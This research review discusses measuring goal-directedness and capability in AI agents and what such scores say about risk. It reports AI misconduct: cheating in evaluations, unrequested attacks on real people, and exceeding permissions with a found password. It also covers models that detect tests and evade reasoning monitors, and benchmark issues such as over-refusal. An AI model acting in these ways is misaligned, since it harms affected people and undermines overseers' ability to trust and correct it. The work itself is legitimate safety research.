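| Developer's choice of training tasks | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If these sources are independent, all three cases give the same correlations, number of factors and loadings. Yet the second factor would be a good measure of persistence in case A and unrelated to persistence in case C.

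Scores also depend on how much work an evaluation allows. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe success rates that rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent may use in one run. The evaluator sets this budget, but how much of it the agent uses before stopping depends partly on its propensity to keep working. If success rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens used, a model that habitually stops after a tenth of its budget will score 10 points lower than an equally skilled one that uses all of it.

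More detailed scoring helps only a little. In a legal benchmark in the corpus of Krsteski and colleagues, a run succeeds only if it passes every one of at least 23 checks. Only 0.17% of runs succeeded, although the average run passed 29% of its checks. An agent that gave up near the end therefore usually got the same zero as one that had barely started. Giving credit for each check separates these two cases, but it hardly changed the order of the agents, with rank correlations of at least 0.975 on all three benchmarks where Krsteski and colleagues could test this. That result is tentative because few agents took these benchmarks (only five in the legal case). Partial credit also doesn't distinguish an agent that stopped early from one that did the whole job badly.

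### Factors from recorded behaviour

A more promising approach is to analyse what agents do instead of how often they succeed. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this with records of 27,803 runs sampled from public benchmarks, covering 80 models in 50 scaffolds. A language model labelled the behaviour in each step, such as planning, analysing or evaluating a result. The researchers used these labels to measure, for example, how often a model planned and what it tended to do next. They also measured its choice of words.

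They then removed the average effect of each task and scaffold, and kept only measures that gave similar results on different runs of the same task, ranked models similarly on different tasks, and differed enough between models. Of 318 measures, 179 met the first criterion, 118 of those also met the second, and 79 met all three. About a third of the behaviors that were stable within a task therefore did not carry over well enough to other tasks.

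Parallel analysis gave two factors for the 31 surviving measures of action and four more for the 48 measures of language. Models score high on the first action factor, "planful", when they state what they will do next at almost every step, and on the second, "deliberate", when they analyse each result before acting. Planfulness correlated 0.38 with task success, but deliberation correlated only 0.06. Stable differences in how models work can therefore have almost no relation to their success rates, so a factor extracted from success rates may not capture them.

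The correlation of 0.38 between planfulness and success is harder to interpret, because newer models were more planful (planfulness correlated 0.42 with release date) and are usually more capable too. If success correlated 0.5 with release date, adjusting for date would reduce the 0.38 to about 0.22. Zhao and colleagues say that planfulness directly aids success, but they didn't hold ability fixed, so their data can't show this.

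Planfulness also differs from goal-directedness, because a model can announce a new plan at every step and never finish one. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness, which may partly reflect how much of the models' reasoning the public records contain.

Asking models about themselves would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues compared the factors with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire and found that planfulness correlated only 0.12 with self-reported conscientiousness. A study of goal-directedness therefore needs records of behaviour from situations where ability isn't the main reason for differences between models.

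### A study that could separate goal-directedness

Such a study would use models released within about three months of each other, so that progress over time could not produce a shared factor. It would include several models from each of several developers, because if a trait varied only between developers, the researchers could not separate it from everything else those developers do differently.

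All the models would work in the same scaffold, with the same tools, permissions and generous token budget. The researchers would then repeat the study in a second scaffold. A trait of the model should still be present in the second scaffold, even if its average level rises or falls.

The jobs would come from several unrelated fields, such as database migration, legal review and laboratory analysis. As in the block experiments by Everitt and colleagues, the researchers would first test the model on each part of a job separately. They would also test whether it can put the steps in order and judge when each one is complete. This answers the objection that a model does poorly on a whole job because it can't combine the parts.

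The researchers would use these results to give each model jobs that it should complete 80% of the time if it fully used its abilities, so stronger models would get harder jobs. Without this matching, a weak model may give up more often just because it gets stuck more often.

Each job would also contain planned situations that bring out particular behaviours:

| Behaviour | Situation in the migration | What the researchers record |
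|---|---|---|
| Giving up | The new database rejects a date format, but the model has the tools to fix it | Share of runs that end with the fix untried and budget left |
| Retrying | A copying command fails | Share of failures after which the model tries something different |
| Asking | Two customer tables exist and the instructions don't say which is current | Share of runs in which the model asks before copying |
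| Exceeding instructions | The old database denies access and an administrator's password is lying in a file | Share of runs in which the model uses the password |

These would stay separate variables and be left out of the success score. They need careful definitions because stopping is sometimes right. Abandoning the job over a date format should count as giving up, but reporting the denied access and waiting should not. People would also have to check a sample of the labels, since a shared labelling error could be mistaken for a shared trait.

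The factor analysis would include static test scores, the separate subtasks, success on the matched jobs, and the behaviours. The loadings below are invented, but they show roughly what the researchers should look for.

| Variable | Distinct factor: ability | Distinct factor: second | No distinct factor: ability | No distinct factor: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science test | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
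| Separate subtasks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Success on matched jobs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Giving up | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Retrying | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

In the first pattern, models that keep trying complete more of the jobs matched to their ability, and science scores barely predict which models keep trying. This would support a goal-directedness factor if the behaviours also loaded on it in every field. That would be a broader result than the consistency Everitt and colleagues found within one environment. In the second pattern, more able models give up less even on matched jobs. Goal-directedness would then be so closely tied to ability in these models that a separate factor would add little.

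Other results would count against a distinct factor. If giving up and retrying were related within database jobs but not between database and legal jobs, they would be habits specific to one kind of work. If the second factor disappeared in the other scaffold, it would be a property of the combination of model and scaffold. If success on whole jobs loaded on a second factor but the behaviours did not, that factor would more likely be a skill the subtasks had missed.

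The meaning of the second factor depends on whether using the borrowed password loads on it. A loading of 0.6 alongside retrying would suggest a general readiness to finish the job by any means. A loading near zero would suggest that persistence and respect for limits are separate traits, so a developer could increase one without weakening the other. One variable is too few to establish a factor for respecting limits, so the jobs would also need other temptations, such as deleting files to free up space. Asking is ambiguous too, because it might reflect caution or just be a good way of reaching the goal.

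The researchers should decide in advance which factor structures to compare, and test them on results left out of the fit, because a flexible structure can match the fitted data by fitting its noise. In Hardy and colleagues' study, a structure with a general factor and separate, uncorrelated factors for each benchmark distinguished right from wrong answers well in held-out data, with a ranking measure of 0.95. Letting the benchmark factors correlate improved one index of fit slightly but cut the ranking measure to 0.77.

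The main practical obstacle is the small number of models. Perhaps 40 suitable ones will appear in three months, and with 40 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Running each model many times would make the behaviour rates more precise but would not add models. A laboratory could do better by including copies of one model it had trained to finish long jobs. If the training changed only the variables that load on the second factor, that factor would have a known cause.

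## What capability factors show about risk

A risk assessment has to establish whether an AI system could cause a particular harm, whether it would tend to, and whether its deployment would let it. For example, an agent migrating a database may be able to use an administrator's password to get past the old database's restrictions. It may or may not do so when it is denied access, and it will only have the opportunity if somebody has left the password where it can find it.

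For a harm that takes a deliberate attempt, the probability in a single run is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

If the password is within reach in half of all runs, the agent tries it in 10% of those, and 80% of its attempts work, the harm occurs in 4% of runs. Moving the password out of reach reduces this to zero without changing the model. When a malicious user gives the instructions, the probability that the model complies replaces the 10%.

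The table compares what a static factor, an agentic factor and a behavioural measure can show about risk. A behavioural measure records what a model does in a chosen situation, such as how often it uses the password.

| Evidence | Could it? | Would it tend to? | Would its deployment let it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static factor | Shows general knowledge and reasoning, and roughly forecasts agentic success | At most a correlation among past models | Nothing |
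| Agentic factor | Shows success on long tasks with tools | Little, because success combines persistence with skill | Little, though comparing scaffolds shows how much tools matter |
| Behavioural measure | Proves an ability if the model uses it, but proves nothing if it doesn't | Shows how often the model acts this way in the situations tested | Shows the effect of permissions if the test varies them |

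Answering the third question requires examining the deployment, because scores alone don't show which tools and passwords the agent has, who checks its work, or how quickly a person can stop it.

### Low scores and high scores

We can learn more about risk from a low capability score than from a high one. If an agent's attempts succeed at most 0.1% of the time, the probability of harm is at most 0.1% per run, however persistent the agent is and however loose its permissions are. If its attempts succeed 90% of the time, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a template for arguments from inability, which developers can use to argue that a system is safe because it lacks the skills for a cyberattack.

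Such an argument only works if the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. AISI found in 2026 that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. A low score may therefore reflect a low compute limit, and an argument that holds today may fail when someone builds a better scaffold.

A general capability score can't replace a test of a specific dangerous skill, even when the two are strongly correlated. Suppose the skill correlates 0.8 with the general factor, both follow a bell curve, and the skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model. A model one standard deviation above average on the general factor then has a 2% chance of reaching that level, and a model two standard deviations above average has a 25% chance. A general score can still help decide which models to test for the skill, provided the cut-off for testing is well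 below the level that causes concern.

Even a valid argument that an AI system is too weak to cause harm covers only harms that take skill. An agent that can't complete a database migration may still delete a table by mistake, and a weak agent with wide permissions could do more accidental damage than a strong one. Even a task the system rarely completes may succeed over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

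A high score doesn't show that a model would do harm, but it means the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to. The developer then has to argue that the model won't try or that the way it is deployed would stop it.

### Do safety scores form a factor of their own?

If scores on different safety benchmarks rose and fell together, as capability scores do, a single safety score might show how a model tends to behave. But in 2024, *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, reported that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

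Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for such overlaps in a larger collection. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and grouped the rest by the concept each is meant to measure. Knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as tests within each group correlated with one another, which is what a general factor would produce.

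The safety tests were much less consistent. Tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with other tests of the same concept. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. For example, one bias test describes two people and asks a question that the description doesn't answer. A model can get this wrong because it relies on a stereotype or reasons badly, and the test ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

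Desai and colleagues compared correlations and did not fit factors. They point out that weak correlations don't prove the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The number of factors is uncertain, because one version of parallel analysis kept three and another kept two.

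The first factor shows why an average safety score can mislead. Two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests correlated 0.89 with each other. Both correlated about −0.7 with a test of whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first two tests and fail the third completely. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

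The contextual harm factor is less convincing. It depends on two benchmarks that correlate at 0.58 and are the only two of the eight scored by text matching. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to correlate even when they are meant to measure different things, so this factor may partly reflect the scoring format.

In both studies, models answered single prompts and did not act in an environment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks, three of which had results for the same 18 models. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and R-Judge tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents.

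The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no factors. A common factor could still exist, because with 18 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be statistically significant. Correlations in such small samples are also unstable. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure correlated −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among all 18.

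Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. R-Judge's main score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With π at 0.527, this is 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which is a problem for assessing risk because the score mixes a model's willingness to do harm with its ability to do it. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on science questions, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but the score alone can't show whether it refused the tasks or tried them and failed.

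Wang and colleagues also compared general knowledge directly with behaviour. They measured knowledge by averaging each model's standardised scores on two static benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. Across 20 models, this average correlated 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. It correlated −0.44 with how often 21 models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so models that knew more tended to avoid them somewhat less often. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40.

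Static knowledge scores predicted agentic success much more consistently than they predicted this kind of misbehaviour. Models with similar knowledge scores still differed in safety, and part of that difference was associated with the developer. With only a few models per developer, chance alone would produce some of this association.

### How often models exceed their instructions

AISI has compared how often models cheat in its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The table combines the cheating rates from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* with AISI's capability results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks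 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate on expert cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | No comparable figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 48.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 68.6% |

For the four models with both figures, the rank correlation between cheating and capability is zero. AISI likewise found no clear trend with capability, and thinks how often a model cheats depends largely on the details of its training. The table fits that view, since both Anthropic models cheated less often than any of the three OpenAI models.

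But this comparison covers five models from two developers, and only four have a capability score here. With four models, even a perfect match or reversal of the two rankings would occur by chance one time in twelve. The capability scores also cover only cyber skills, and AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

The cheating rates are more reliable than the correlation. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating disrupted METR's time-horizon estimate, could easily be chance.

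However, NIST, the US standards agency, describes a study in which more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave the models impossible versions of common benchmarks, so they could not succeed honestly. Most of AISI's tasks had a legitimate solution, so capability may matter more when there is none.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. By subtraction, the figures are:

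| Model | Runs | Runs with unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 |

The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. They are therefore weaker evidence of a stable tendency than nine independent runs would be. The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs.

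In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra is also far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate on long cyber scenarios of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. This pair of models would suggest that the tendency to carry out unrequested attacks rises with capability.

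However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions in the company's own tests. Both findings can be true if the tendency depends on the situation. In that case, a rate from one test is a poor estimate of a general trait, and researchers would need a study like the one outlined earlier to find out whether such a trait exists.

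Capability affects risk even if the rate of harmful attempts stays constant, as AISI points out. If an agent makes a harmful attempt in 10% of runs and its success rate rises from 20% to 60%, the harm rises from 2% to 6% of runs.

### Can high capability exist without agency?

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues think that developers could build very capable systems that are not agents. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but does not act in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. Another would answer questions by weighing the predictions of all these theories:

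$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

To estimate how probable each possible answer to a question is, the system gives more weight to theories that the data make more probable. If asked whether a migration script will lose records, it might give a 7% chance. Its training would reward accurate probabilities and not whatever happens after someone reads the answer, so it should have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

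Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for scientific research and as a guard on other AI systems. An agent would submit each proposed action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. If the proposal works, a system could top every static benchmark and have no goals of its own. The usual correlation between static scores and agentic success would then be a poor guide to the system's behaviour.

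Critics reply that people can easily turn a capable system into an agent. A short program could ask the Scientist AI which command was most likely to get the records moved, run that command, report the result and ask again. Gwern Branwen argues in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will tend to win in the market because they save their users work. Agents may also become more intelligent than passive systems, Branwen argues, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. On this view, general capability remains a useful warning sign even for a system that only answers questions.

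Ruan and colleagues' early success in predicting models' agentic scores gives the critics some support, since developers had trained those models mainly on language and code. Today's leading models are a worse test of the dispute, because developers train them to act as agents from the start.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that the goal then comes from the short program, and a company that controls access could refuse to run it, though only until others have a copy of the model. If Soares is right that success at long, unpredictable projects requires something like wanting, a Scientist AI would also have to leave such projects to people or give up part of its safety.

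Researchers could measure how readily a non-agentic model can be converted into an agent. They could give the model to a team with a fixed budget and see how close the team gets to the success rate of a purpose-built agent. If a week of work closed most of the gap, a high score on static tests would be a strong warning about what people could build from the model. It still wouldn't show what the model tends to do before anyone converts it. The critics are therefore probably right to treat general capability as a warning, but it doesn't measure agency.

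### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks use capability as a trigger for precautions. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, defines the level at which it would become a serious threat, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical cyber threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the restrictions that followed, including stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model, monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, and controls to detect unauthorised behaviour. These restrictions limit what the model has the opportunity to do and help people notice if it attempts something harmful, but they don't make it less capable.

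Frameworks set thresholds for specific dangers rather than a general factor. This is sensible because skills don't all improve together, and a general score would hide the differences. Astra's success on long cyber scenarios more than doubled, but Irregular found that its performance on evasion tasks was essentially the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A general score is most useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests. Matching scores are not enough to treat two models as equally safe, and the European *Code of Practice* sets other conditions for doing so.

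Thresholds can also come too late if evaluators test a model only before its public release. AISI's incident happened in a research setting, with model configurations that the public could not use. Safeguards therefore have to cover internal use and testing as well.

### Models that recognise tests

Frameworks rely on capability partly because propensity is hard to measure. A model that recognises a propensity test can behave well just for that test, but it can't pass a difficult capability test without having the ability or cheating.

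Suppose an agent would misuse a password in 10% of ordinary runs but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will see misuse in only 1% of their runs. Evaluators who see no misuse in 300 independent runs can usually conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But if the agent recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only 30 are informative, and the limit rises to about 10%.

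OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, partly because there is evidence that it can detect when it is being evaluated.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes its targets are fictional may attack them when it would leave real ones alone. AISI could not establish how far the agent in its own incident believed it was in a test. The same action could therefore result from a willingness to harm people or from a mistaken belief about the situation, and these call for different remedies.

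Asking a model about its behavior doesn't reliably reveal cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some did not mention it. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to.

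Statistical checks may detect some cases where a model behaves differently in tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on certain ones. When models were cautious only on certain questions, their results showed odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. A check for these patterns caught at least 80% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%, but only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for both kinds. The researchers did not test models that had learned to avoid detection. If a model has always behaved differently in tests, comparing its results with earlier ones would not help.

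More realistic tests may still miss behaviour that appears only after weeks of real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged during monitored use inside Anthropic, after an initial 24-hour review. It recommends releasing such models in stages, monitoring them live and repeatedly deciding whether to continue.
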